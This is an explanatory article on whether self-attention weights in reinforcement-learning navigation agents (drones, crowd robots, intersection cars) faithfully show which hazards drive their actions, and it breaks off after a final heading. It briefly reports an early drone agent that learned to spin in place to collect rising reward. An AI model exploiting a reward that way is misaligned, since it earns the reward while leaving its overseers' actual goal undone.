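# Self-attention as an explanation of how deep reinforcement learning agents avoid hazards

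## What does self-attention do inside a navigation policy?

Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that earn high reward. Engineers have used it to fly simulated drones without hitting walls, steer robots through crowds and drive simulated cars across busy intersections. Some of these networks contain self-attention, a computation that gives every item in a scene (a pedestrian, a car, a patch of the camera image) a weight between 0 and 1. The weight sets how much that item's information counts in a sum that the rest of the network uses. Many researchers have extracted these weights, drawn them over the scene, and taken the picture to show which hazards made the agent turn, brake or wait. How far the picture supports that interpretation depends on what the weights are and what the network does with them afterwards.

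### The agent and its penalties

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a loop. At each time step, the agent takes an action in its current state, moves to a new state and receives a numerical reward. Its sensors often capture only part of the state, called the observation. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, usually counting later rewards less than earlier ones.

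For a navigation policy trained by reinforcement learning, a hazard is anything that lowers the agent's reward when the agent hits it, enters it or comes too close. *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic* (Leurent and Mercat, 2019) trains a simulated car to cross a four-way intersection. The car observes a list of nearby vehicles with their positions, velocities and headings. It can slow down, hold its speed or speed up, while a separate controller steers. It earns 1 for driving at top speed, 0 for anything slower and −5 for a collision. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) trains a robot to move through a crowd and includes an explicit penalty for coming too close. The robot loses 0.25 for a collision, loses a smaller, graded amount for passing within 0.2 metres of a person, and gains 1 for reaching its goal.

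A penalty that arrives at the moment of the crash is late for an agent that needed to brake two seconds earlier. Value estimates close the gap. The action-value Q(s, a) is the future reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and the method known as Q-learning corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and α is the learning rate. If the estimate for "speed up" starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and speeding up ends the drive in a crash with a reward of −5, the new estimate is 0 + 0.1 × (−5 − 0) = −0.5. Over thousands of drives, the lower estimates spread to earlier actions. When every action in a state leads to a crash, the action that led to that state loses value too, and so on back to states where braking still helped.

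There are too many possible traffic scenes to list in a table, so some agents use a value network, a neural network that estimates the future reward from a state or from an action in a state. Leurent and Mercat's car takes the action with the highest estimate. Chen and colleagues' value network scores states, and their robot compares 80 candidate velocities (5 speeds in 16 directions) by the reward each brings and the value of the state it leads to. Other agents have a network that outputs the action directly.

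Training adjusts the network using errors about reward. These errors change the attention layers only to the extent that those layers affect the value estimates or the actions. In the ordinary set-up, no part of the training favours attention weights that a person could interpret.

### From a scene to tokens

Attention assigns weights to separate items called tokens, and sometimes the scene is already divided into them. In the intersection task, each vehicle is one token, made of six numbers: two for position, two for velocity, and the cosine and sine of its heading. An ordinary fully connected network handles such a list poorly because it needs an input of fixed length and treats the same cars in a different order as a new input. Just 14 cars can be listed in about 87 billion orders. Leurent and Mercat also tried the usual alternative, a grid laid over the road (theirs had 32 × 32 cells,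 each 2 metres across), which removes the ordering problem but needs more cells to be more accurate. Attention let them keep the compact list because it accepts any number of tokens and its weighted sum doesn't depend on their order.

A camera image does not come divided into the tokens that self-attention needs. In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) made tokens from pixels with a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and produces a coarser grid called a feature map. Each cell of an n × n feature map holds k numbers that describe how the filters responded there. They appended the cell's x and y coordinates to preserve its position and treated each of the n² cells as a token. In *Interpretable UAV Collision Avoidance using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas, Olshanskyi and colleagues (2021) used the same method for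 a simulated drone with a depth camera, which records the distance to each point in view.

The choice of token affects what can be said about attention weights. If a pedestrian is a token, the weight on the pedestrian is a single number. If cells are tokens, a wall may spread over a dozen of them, and some cells will hold half a wall and half a doorway, so an analyst has to choose which cells to add up to get "the weight on the wall". Zambaldi and colleagues used cells because this leaves open what counts as an entity, which is convenient for learning but makes the weights harder to interpret.

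Recent driving agents take in many kinds of token. Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, studied agents that process 280 tokens at a time: 5 for the agent's own car, 40 for other road users, 200 for points on the road, 25 for traffic lights and 10 for the planned route. The 40 tokens cover only the 8 nearest road users, each at 5 successive moments, so each of those road users accounts for 5 tokens. A large attention total for one kind of token has to be compared with the number of tokens of that kind. If every token had the same weight, the road points would still take 71% of the attention because they make up 200 of the 280 tokens.

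### From tokens to weights

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the form of attention that most of these agents use, originally for machine translation. Learned matrices turn each token's vector into three others: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve for matching. The value vector (no relation to the value network, despite the name) carries the content that the layer passes on. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and with d standing for the length of a key, the whole operation is

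Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Suppose a robot faces a wall, a pedestrian and a gap, each represented by one token, and the network has computed one query from the robot's own motion and goal. In this invented example, d is 4, the query is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) for the wall, (1, 1, 0, 0) for the pedestrian and (1, −1, 0, 0) for the gap. The dot product multiplies the query and each key entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, here 11.107.

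| Token | Dot product | Scaled score | e to that power | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 4 | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| Pedestrian | 2 | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

The layer's output is 0.665 times the wall's value vector, plus 0.245 times the pedestrian's, plus 0.090 times the gap's. Each token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its weight.

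A picture of the attention weights doesn't show some effects of the softmax. The weights always add up to 1, so each one measures a relative share rather than an absolute amount. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same three weights as 2, 1 and 0, because only the differences between scores matter. A token's weight can also change when nothing about the token has changed. If a second wall with a score of 2.0 is added to the scene, the first wall's weight drops from 0.665 to 0.400.

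Dividing by √d helps with training. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With keys of length 64, typical scores would have a magnitude of around 8, and two scores that differ by 8 give weights in a ratio of nearly 3,000 to 1. At such extremes, the softmax output barely changes when the scores change slightly, so learning slows. Thomas and colleagues write their formula without the √d. In the example, omitting it would change the wall's weight to 0.867 and the gap's to 0.016. A trained network could compensate by learning smaller queries and keys, so the sharpness of an attention map depends partly on this design choice and is a poor guide to how much an obstacle matters.

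Most agents run several such computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. A single head blends whatever it combines into one weighted average, so having several heads lets the network gather different things from different places. The original translation model had eight heads per layer, the intersection car has two, and the drone has three. The layer joins the heads' outputs and passes them on. Showing attention as a single picture requires choosing one head or averaging them, and averaging can change which input has the most weight. If a second head in the example gave 0.1 to the wall, 0.1 to the pedestrian and 0.8 to the gap, the averages would be 0.38, 0.17 and 0.45, and the gap would rank highest.

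The policy still does a good deal of computation after the weighted sum before it chooses an action. In the agent of Zambaldi and colleagues, a small network processes the joined outputs and adds the result back to the original token. This block may repeat several times. The agent then keeps only the largest value of each feature across all the cells, and another small network turns these values into action probabilities and a value estimate.

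### Where the query comes from

The worked example had one query, but self-attention has one for every token, because queries, keys and values are all computed from the same tokens. With n tokens, each head produces n × n weights, one row per query. A single attention map over a drone's camera image must therefore show either one chosen row or some average of all the rows.

Leurent and Mercat designed ego-attention, a reduced version of self-attention. Every vehicle, including the agent's own car, supplies keys and values, but only the agent's car supplies a query. Each head therefore produces a single row of weights, one per vehicle, which the researchers can draw as lines of different thickness from the agent's car to the others. The resulting picture is easier to read than those from the other designs.

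In cross-attention, the queries come from a different set of vectors than the keys and values do. Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation*, use both self-attention and cross-attention in a robot with legs and wheels. Self-attention first mixes the cells of a feature map from the robot's depth camera. Cross-attention then compresses the map into one vector, with a query computed from the robot's speed, rotation, tilt, previous action and goal. Because self-attention comes first, the cell over a pillar already contains information from elsewhere in the image when cross-attention weights it. The driving agents of Benabdelouahad and colleagues also use cross-attention, but their queries come from 16 vectors that the network learned in training, which correspond to nothing in the scene. To get one distribution over the 280 tokens,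 the researchers average over all the queries and heads.

Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions above. Chen and colleagues call their mechanism self-attention, but it has no queries or keys. A small network scores each pedestrian from a description of that pedestrian and the average description of the crowd, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. These weights still add up to 1, and the same questions of interpretation apply to them.

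| Agent | Tokens | Where the scores come from | Reward for a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, Thomas and colleagues | Feature-map cells | A query from every cell | −10 |
| Crowd robot, Chen and colleagues | Pedestrians | A small scoring network | −0.25 |
| Intersection car, Leurent and Mercat | Vehicles | A query from the agent's own car | −5 |
| Legged-wheeled robot, Yang and colleagues | Feature-map cells | Queries from every cell, then one from the robot's motion and goal | A penalty among several other terms |
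| Driving agents, Benabdelouahad and colleagues | 280 mixed tokens | 16 learned queries | −1 |

### Attention weights and saliency maps

Researchers also use the word "attention" for heat maps that don't come from an attention layer. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared the "attention" of people with that of game-playing agents that had no attention layers. They blurred a small region of the screen, ran the network again, and measured how much the numbers just before its final output changed (half the squared distance between the two sets). Repeating this across the screen gives a heat map that is brightest where losing detail changed these numbers most.

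A saliency map shows how important each part of the input is, and is computed from outside the network's attention layers. Blurring or masking the input can produce one, as can gradients, which measure how strongly an output would respond to a tiny change in the input or in an intermediate layer. Guo and colleagues decided against gradients because the resulting maps often highlight irrelevant regions. *Narrate2Nav* (2025) uses the term "attention maps" for coloured images of the activations in the last layer of a robot's vision encoder. These show where the encoder responded strongly and involve no softmax weights over tokens.

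The overlap in names occurs throughout the field. Saulières counts 32 works that explain single actions with saliency maps, of which 15 get the map from an attention mechanism, 10 from altering the input and 7 from gradients, and notes that writers also call all of these attention maps or attention masks. The distinction still matters because an attention weight and a blurring score can disagree. An attention weight is a coefficient that the network multiplies by while computing its action, so it is part of the mechanism but does not measure an effect on the output. A blurring score compares two runs of the network, with and without the blur, so it measures the effect of that particular blur but does not show how the network produced it.

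### What people infer from a large weight

Vaswani and colleagues wrote cautiously that, as a "side benefit", self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". Claims in work on navigation have been stronger. Thomas and colleagues describe visualising the weights as a major use of attention models, which gives a better understanding of how the network makes its decisions. This assumes that a large weight on an obstacle means that the obstacle drove the action.

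Yang and colleagues overlaid their robot's cross-attention weights on a depth image with two pillars. The weights fell on the left pillar when the robot turned left, on both when it went straight, and on the right pillar when it turned right. When the researchers changed the direction of movement by hand, the weights shifted to match. They conclude that the policy has learned to pick out the spatial cues critical for navigation.

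That may well be true, but the experiment shows only that the robot's motion influences the attention weights. The query is computed partly from the robot's own velocity, so changing the direction changed the query, which changed the weights. To support the claim about hazards, someone would also have to change the pillar and see whether the velocity command changes.

Research on language models distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that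 a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation gives the model's real grounds. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation, because it invites unwarranted trust.

An explanation can also be useful without accurately describing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with it because the nicer-looking highlights go with the correct answers, but every highlight would be a false account of how the model reached its answer. A drone's attention map could similarly light up some nearby obstacle before good manoeuvres and a patch of empty floor before bad ones. An operator would learn from it when to take over, but not why the drone turned.

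Agreement with human judgement doesn't show that a saliency map is faithful to the network. Guo and colleagues found that their agents' saliency maps became more like human gaze maps over training, with the average correlation rising from 0.17 to 0.32. This similarity makes the maps easier to believe, but a person would already have to understand the network to tell whether they were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give this reason for keeping human judgement out of tests of faithfulness.

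They also warn against assuming that attention is inherently interpretable because it is part of the model. They see this as another claim to verify, and a heat map is also a claim, about which parts of the input mattered more than others. Benabdelouahad and colleagues, writing about driving six years later, accept that attention weights are not necessarily faithful, but set that question aside to study how the reward shapes the weights.

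For a navigation agent, the claim can mean two things, one stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that the agent uses the obstacle, meaning that its action could have been different if the obstacle had been different and everything else the same. An agent that passes an obstacle without slowing still uses it if a nearer or faster one would have made it brake. The stronger claim is that the agent reasons about the obstacle. Zambaldi and colleagues brought this way of speaking into DRL when they described attention as a means of reasoning about relations between entities. A drone that always turned away from the smallest reading on its depth camera would use every wall it met, but hardly anyone would say that it reasoned about the walls.

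## What did the attention of a collision-avoiding drone show?

In the title of their paper, Thomas and colleagues call their simulated drone with a depth camera interpretable. In the abstract, they also say that its algorithm can "effectively reason" and that being interpretable makes it usable under real-world conditions. Their evidence is crash counts for two agents and a figure with two attention pictures.

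### The drone's task

Thomas and colleagues trained the drone in AirSim, a Microsoft simulator, to keep flying without hitting anything. It had no destination. At each time step the network received five stacked depth images, because a single image doesn't show how the drone is moving. It then chose one of four actions: fly straight at 1 metre per second, fly straight at 2 metres per second, or turn 30 degrees left or right and continue at 1 metre per second.

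The reward depends on β, the smallest depth reading in a window at the centre of the image. The window spans 20% of the image's width and 20% of its height, or 4% of its area.

- After a collision: −10
- If β is more than 3: 3 + β/5
- If β is less than 3: −3/(β + 0.5)

A drone with 10 units of clear space ahead earns 5 points for that step. At 3.1 units it earns 3.62, and at 2.9 units it loses 0.88. A wall outside the window doesn't affect the reward until the drone hits it, and the simulation ignores minor brushes.

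This reward does not require the drone to go anywhere. In an early version, the two turning actions had no forward motion, and the agent learned to spin in place indefinitely while its rewards increased. The researchers added forward motion to the turns, and they stress the importance of watching the training videos.

The network follows a design that Zambaldi and colleagues used on Box-World, a puzzle game about keys and locked boxes. Its three attention heads relate every cell of the feature map to every other, and later layers pool the results into four value estimates, one per action. For comparison, Thomas and colleagues trained a second agent the same way, using a convolutional network without attention. Both agents trained for 8,000 epochs, and their training curves looked similar.

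### Fewer crashes for nearly the same reward

For testing, the researchers froze both networks, switched off random exploratory actions and flew each drone for 1,000 time steps in three environments. The basic environment was the one used in training. The complex environment was new and full of cylindrical and rectangular beams. The turbulent environment was the basic one with added rain, snow and falling leaves, which disturbed the depth images.

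| Environment | Crashes, with attention | Crashes, without | Average reward, with attention | Average reward, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 8 | 2.406 | 2.459 |
| Complex | 1 | 5 | 2.160 | 2.319 |
| Turbulent | 1 | 10 | −7.809 | −7.830 |

The paper reports 9 crashes for the second agent in the basic environment in its text but 8 in its table, a discrepancy too small to matter here. Across all three tests, the second agent crashed 23 times and the other agent twice. If the crashes were independent, a difference this large would almost never occur by chance.

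The crashes may well not be independent, though. After each one, the simulator returned the drone to its starting position, and an agent that takes no exploratory actions is liable to repeat itself. Eight crashes could be the same mistake repeated at one corner. The comparison also used only one trained agent of each kind. DRL agents with the same design can turn out quite differently after separate training runs, so the counts are weaker evidence about the two designs than about these two agents.

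The near-equal rewards surprised Thomas and colleagues, who suggest that the attention agent had learned a more robust policy and call for further investigation. The rewards were close partly because each crash affects one step in a thousand, so eight crashes lower an average of about 2.4 by only 0.1. The average mostly reflects how much open space the drone had in front of it between crashes, and the agent without attention did slightly better on this. With crash steps left out, it averaged about 2.56 in the basic environment and 2.38 in the complex one, compared with 2.41 and 2.17 for the attention agent.

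The figures for turbulent conditions are harder to explain. Under the printed formula, a step without a collision can't earn less than −6, so even ten crashes in 1,000 steps could lower the average only to −6.04, but the table lists both agents at about −7.8. Thomas and colleagues blame leaves drifting close to the depth sensor, which would explain values near −6 but nothing lower. Either the formula or the table must differ from what the simulation computed.

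### What picture would have counted against the reading?

The attention figure shows one frame each from the turbulent and basic environments, with the attention weights in green. Much of the weight falls on the walls farthest from the drone. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the agent was trying to focus on the best distance for increasing its reward.

This guess is sensible, given that the reward grows with open space. But the result is odd if attention is meant to show which hazards the drone was avoiding, since the farthest wall is the one it is least likely to hit next. The guess also doesn't fit the reward table well. If weighting far walls helped the drone find open space, the attention agent should have collected more of the reward for open space, but it collected slightly less in the two environments with undisturbed images.

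The researchers called the placement in the basic frame "sub-par" because the agent should have focused on an opening next to the walls. They thought that larger rewards for keeping clear of obstacles might improve it. They took the weights as a sign of what the agent was trying to do when these fell where they expected, but otherwise blamed the agent, without considering that the weights might mean something else.

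Other pictures would have been just as easy to explain. Weight on the nearest wall could be read as attention to the danger, and weight on the opening as a search for a way out. The researchers had not said beforehand which pictures would count against their interpretation, and it is hard to think of one that would have. They could have predicted, for instance, that the brightest cells would lie on the side the drone was about to turn towards. A bright left wall before a right turn would then have contradicted the prediction. But they do not report which action followed either frame.

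A depth image stores distant surfaces as larger numbers, so another possibility is that the attention layer simply gives high scores to cells with large inputs, whether or not they matter for steering. Drawing the same picture for an untrained copy of the network would have been an easy way to check this.

The way the researchers made the picture matters too, and they don't describe it. They give neither the size of the grid nor the rule that turned the weights into shades of green. A 10 × 10 grid would have 100 cells, so three heads would produce 3 × 100 × 100 = 30,000 weights for a picture with room for 100. Here is an invented case with one head and three cells:

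| Query from | Weight on near wall | Weight on far wall | Weight on opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near wall | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Far wall | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Opening | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average of the rows | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

For the same network at the same moment, the far wall would be brightest in a picture of the average, but the near wall would be brightest in a picture of the opening's row. The average also counts every row equally, although the later pooling step may discard most of what some cells gathered.

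### Did attention prevent the crashes?

Thomas and colleagues attribute the attention agent's performance in bad weather to its ability to relate objects and attend to the relevant parts of the scene, but they did not test this causal explanation. They counted fewer crashes for the attention agent, though they tested only one agent per design. They based their judgement that its weights looked reasonable on two frames, one of which they criticised themselves.

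Comparing the drone with the second agent, which had no attention, can't show whether weighting the far walls helps. Adding an attention layer can change other things as well, such as the number of adjustable parameters, and the paper doesn't give the sizes of the two networks. Even a perfectly matched pair would only show that the layer helps. Testing the effect of weighting the far walls would require changing the attention weights inside the trained drone and counting the crashes again.

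*NSM-CBAM Planner* compares designs more carefully. Its drone has a memory module that uses attention over image regions and feature channels, which is a different mechanism from self-attention. Without the module, the drone reached its goal safely in 89% and 87% of trials in two test environments. With memory and both kinds of attention, it did so in 94% and 92.5%. Memory alone or either kind of attention alone gave a smaller gain. Each result averages five evaluation runs of 200 random start and goal positions. This is decent evidence that the whole module helps, but it doesn't show what any particular weight does. *AttentionSwarm* (2025) makes a bolder claim, that a swarm of racing drones adapts quickly because of attention on moving obstacles.

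### Later drones with attention weights

Some later drone papers use "attention" to mean something other than attention weights. *CMRL* (2026) uses it for gradient-based saliency maps, *Understanding visual attention beehind bee-inspired UAV navigation* (2025) for a small network with no attention layer, and *Vision Transformers for End-to-End Vision-Based Quadrotor Obstacle Avoidance* (2024) for the activations of a plain convolutional network. Among the studies that plot real attention weights, an early one comes closest to a test. Neither it nor the later analyses described here changed the weights themselves to see whether the drone would fly differently.

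In that early study, *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021) had each drone weight its neighbours with a small scoring network adapted from the crowd robot of Chen and colleagues. To see whether the network had learned to favour neighbours that were close and flying towards the drone, they had two pairs of simulated drones swap places and recorded the weights at one moment. One drone gave a weight of 0.61 to the neighbour on a collision course with it, and that neighbour gave it 0.57. Each drone had three neighbours, so equal weights would have been 0.33. The other two drones spread their weights almost evenly.

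Next, Batra and colleagues set the neighbours' relative velocities to zero in the input and computed the weights again, and the weights became much more even. They could have stayed the same, so this test is better evidence than a picture alone, and it shows that the weights depended on velocity in that scene. But the researchers fed the altered input to the attention part of the network and reported only the weights, so we don't know whether the motors would have responded differently. Yang and colleagues' experiment with the two pillars has the same gap.

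The swarm study also trained each design four times, which gives stronger evidence than a single run. Attention gave the best results, ahead of an encoder that averages the neighbours, and the difference was largest when the drones had to crowd together. The physical drones had tiny processors, so they flew with a small version of the averaging encoder. They also performed well when swapping places in teams of four. Avoiding other drones therefore does not always require giving them unequal weights.

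In *LEARN*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) drew attention weights as coloured rings around 47-gram drones. Their network has one encoding for the drone's own motion, one for its neighbours and one for obstacles, so no weight corresponds to a particular pillar. The weight on the drone's own motion was always prominent, and the researchers left it out and rescaled the other two to add up to 1. If the three weights were 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the rings would show 0.70 for neighbours and 0.30 for obstacles, and a viewer couldn't tell that both original weights were small.

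Chiu and colleagues offered an explanation for each pattern they saw. They said that drones giving much weight to neighbours were negotiating for space, and that drones giving much weight to obstacles were looking for a free path. One drone gave little weight to an obstacle close to it, which they attributed to the drone flying parallel to the obstacle with other drones nearby. Any of these explanations may be correct. The researchers trained versions without the safety-based reward and versions without memory in the value network, but none without attention.

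The same flexibility appears in work on a humanoid robot. *Collision-Aware Humanoid Whole-Body Control under Imperfect Tracking Targets* (2026) explains attention weight on nearby obstacles by their proximity and weight on a distant wall by the robot's direction of travel. Together, these two explanations can account for many different attention patterns. When no obstacle is close, most of the weight goes to a "sink" token that doesn't represent any point in the scene.

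Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the causal claim most plainly in *Omni-IGN*. Their real drone uses four cameras to search for the place shown in a photograph, and the network gives each camera view one weight, which would be 25% if all four were equal. In one flight, the right-hand view, which contained the blue blocks from the photograph, had a weight of 38% at the first step, and the researchers write, "That's why the drone turns right instantly after taking off." During final approaches, the front view's weight rose to 62%, which they take as proof that the network recognised its target. In a cluttered office, the weights stayed nearly even for much of the flight, which they take as a sign of exploration.

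Yan and colleagues trained a version without the self-attention module, and its success rate on their main benchmark was 84.5% instead of 87.8%. That comparison measures the value of the module but does not test the explanation of the right turn. The attention weights are also weak evidence about hazards, because the training reward had no penalty for collisions and a separate safety layer corrected any command that seemed likely to cause one.

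In one case it is unclear what the plotted numbers are. *Multi-Head Attention Deep Q-Network with Prioritized Experience Replay for UAV Path Planning* (2026) labels its four heads "obstacle", "target", "energy" and "wind", and reports weights of 0.92 for the obstacle head and 0.25 for the target head among dense obstacles. In the architecture as described, all four heads receive the same single vector of 64 numbers, so these figures can't be softmax weights within a head, because a softmax over one token always gives 1. They can't be shares divided among the heads either, because those two alone add up to more than 1.

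## Which pedestrians and vehicles do attention weights pick out?

Each weight on a listed pedestrian or vehicle belongs to a single object with a known position, speed and heading, unlike a weight on an image cell. Researchers can therefore compare the weights with the objects' distances and use a simple rule, such as "weight the nearest person most", as a null baseline. The weights are evidence of something more elaborate than distance only if this rule fails to explain their pattern. Lists also make experiments easier, because deleting a pedestrian takes one line of code, whereas erasing one from a depth image requires filling in whatever was behind them.

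Lists also leave things out. An object that isn't on the list can't receive a weight, however dangerous it is.

### An approaching person outweighs the nearest one

Chen and colleagues designed their crowd-navigation robot partly in response to an earlier one that fed information about people into a memory network in order of distance, with the nearest person last. That order reflects the assumption that the nearest people matter most. Chen and colleagues expected speed and direction to matter too, and had their robot learn each person's importance during training.

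For each person i, a small network turns three inputs into a vector eᵢ: the robot's own state, the person's state, and a local map. The map is a 4 × 4 grid of one-metre cells centred on the person, and it records where that person's neighbours are and how they are moving. With ψ for the scoring network, ē for the crowd's average vector and wᵢ for the softmax of the scores, the rest is:

αᵢ = ψ(eᵢ, ē)

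c = Σᵢ wᵢ hᵢ

Here hᵢ is a second vector computed from eᵢ, and c summarizes the whole crowd. The last part of the value network estimates the future reward from c and the robot's state.

The softmax covers only the people, so a lone person gets a weight of 1 whether they are about to collide with the robot or walking away from it.

In the simulation, people start around a circle with a radius of 4 metres and walk to the opposite side, so they meet in the middle. The people follow ORCA, a hand-written avoidance rule in which each agent does its share of the sidestepping. Chen and colleagues ran 500 random tests in which people could not see the robot, so the robot had to do all the avoiding, and another 500 in which people reacted to it.

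| Robot's method | Success, robot invisible | Average time | Success, robot visible | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 43% | 10.86 s | 99% | 12.29 s |
| One person at a time, worst case | 78% | 10.80 s | 94% | 10.82 s |
| Memory network, people in order of distance | 95% | 11.82 s | 98% | 11.29 s |
| Attention | 100% | 10.55 s | 99% | 10.58 s |
| Attention with local maps | 100% | 10.46 s | 100% | 10.59 s |

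The methods differ most in the invisible setting, where the memory network failed in about 25 of its 500 runs and the robot with attention but no local maps finished all of its runs. In the visible setting, the two differ by about five runs, which could easily be chance. The attention robot was still faster there, and it spent 2% of its time uncomfortably close to people, compared with 5% for the memory network.

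These are good results for the design as a whole, but they don't show that unequal weights were responsible. Chen and colleagues kept the last part of the value network the same across the learned methods and changed how the networks described and combined people, but they did not train a version that gave everyone the same weight. Batra and colleagues did make that comparison with a drone swarm, and averaging the neighbours came second to attention.

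The evidence about the weights themselves comes from a single crowded frame, which shows five people and was produced by the version with local maps. Person 4, the farthest away, has the lowest weight. Person 5, who is fairly near but walking away, also has a low weight. Person 2 is the nearest and has a high weight, but person 3 has the highest. Chen and colleagues judge that person 3 is the most likely to come closest to the robot in the next few steps.

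This pattern is better than the nearest-person rule, which would have given person 2 the most weight. It fits a slightly better rule, "weight whoever will soon be nearest", which would be useful for a network to learn. But it is one moment from hundreds of runs of about ten seconds each, and a random ranking of five people would put persons 1, 2 and 3 above the other two one time in ten. One could have checked whether the frame was typical by counting, across all 500 tests, how often the heaviest weight fell on the person who came closest over the next two seconds.

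For the same scene, Chen and colleagues also plotted the value that each learned method gives to every speed and direction. This plot is more direct evidence of why the robot turned than the attention plot is, because the robot uses these values to choose how to move.

The method that considers one person at a time gives low values only in the direction of person 2, the nearest. The memory network overestimates the value of high speeds towards the goal, where persons 1 and 3 are about to cross. Both attention robots avoid that mistake. The one without local maps slows down and waits, while the one with them favors turning to pass behind persons 1 and 3. Since both robots use attention, having an attention layer doesn't by itself explain the turn.

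### One decision, 80 sets of weights

Each of the robot's 80 candidate velocities leads to a different next state, which feeds into the vectors eᵢ, so the scoring network produces a new set of weights for each candidate. With five people, one decision involves 80 × 5 = 400 weights, but the attention picture shows only five. The paper doesn't specify which candidate velocity those five weights come from.

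Later code from the same first author, *RelationalGraphLearning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020), includes a version of the attention robot. It loops over the candidate velocities, which by then include standing still, and stores a candidate's weights whenever its value is the best so far, so the weights stored at the end are those for the chosen velocity. The earlier picture probably came from similar code, though the later code isn't proof of that. If so, the picture shows the weights for the velocity the robot chose, computed for a scene one step in the future.

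The choice matters because a decision to turn is also a decision against going straight. Here is an invented case with three people and three candidates:

| Candidate | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Slow down | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Turn left | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The robot may have turned left because A made going straight a bad idea. But A's large weight belongs to going straight, a candidate the robot rejected, so the picture doesn't show it. The stored weights make C look like the reason for the turn, though C may only be the person the robot has to watch on the way around.

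The 80 sets may be similar in practice. In the later code, each time step lasts a quarter of a second, so a person walking at 1 metre per second moves only 25 centimetres. But the robot's velocity can point in any of 16 directions. Plotting the range of each person's weight across the candidates would show how much the choice of set matters.

### A turning car loses its weight

Leurent and Mercat's intersection car doesn't have this problem. Its network takes the current scene and outputs values for all three actions at once, so each head has one set of weights per decision. Each head can also put weight on the car's own token when no other vehicle matters.

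Leurent and Mercat compared ego-attention with a fully connected network that takes a fixed-length list as input and a convolutional network that takes a grid. Each network has about 30,000 to 34,000 adjustable parameters. They trained each design over 4,000 episodes with 120 random seeds, the starting numbers that make one training run differ from another. Their comparison is therefore much more reliable than the drone comparison, which used one trained agent of each kind.

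The list network learned to accelerate for quick rewards and crashed often. The grid network learned to brake, but moved on only once the intersection was completely clear. The ego-attention network also learned to slow down, but it used gaps in traffic and crossed in front of vehicles that were far away or slow enough. It earned clearly more reward than the other two.

The attention pictures come from a policy trained for left turns, which cross the most traffic. One of its two heads gave weight only to vehicles coming from the left, and the other only to vehicles in front or to the right. Nothing in the training required this division. Both heads gave more weight to vehicles likely to collide with the car, and the weights tended to rise as those vehicles came closer.

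One episode shows the sequence well:

- At the start, one head weights a vehicle on the left and the other weights a vehicle in front.
- When the left vehicle has passed, its head switches at once to the next vehicle from the left.
- When the front vehicle has passed, the other head's weight moves to the agent's own car.
- After the last vehicle from the left has gone, the weight rests on the agent's own car, and it drives on.

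The most informative example is a pair of frames. In the first, the car has stopped, and most of the attention weight is on an approaching vehicle whose direction is still uncertain. In the second, that vehicle has begun to turn right, out of the car's path. Its weight drops, and the car immediately starts accelerating. A rule based on distance alone would not explain this, because the response followed a small change in the vehicle's heading. Leurent and Mercat also wrote, when describing the design, that the agent should attend to vehicles that are close or in conflict with its route. The frames could have contradicted that expectation, though "close or in conflict" is broad enough to fit many patterns of attention.

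The two frames don't establish that the drop in weight made the car stop braking. The other vehicle's heading is part of its token, so it affects both the token's weight and its value vector. The new heading could have changed the car's action through the value vector even if the weight had stayed high. Separating the two effects would require holding the weight at its old level while the heading changed and checking whether the car still accelerated.

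The results from 120 seeds support the claim about reward, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 120 trained networks divided the work between left and front-right. The division would be evidence about the task if most of them did, but a quirk of the network the researchers chose to draw if only a few did.

Leurent and Mercat trained one policy on a road without priority and another on a road with it, then put both in the same starting position. The first yielded to incoming vehicles, while the second was more aggressive because it had learned that others would give way. This difference in behaviour is good evidence that the policies had learned how other drivers respond, but the comparison doesn't include their attention weights.

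### Closer cars get more weight, but the driving gets riskier

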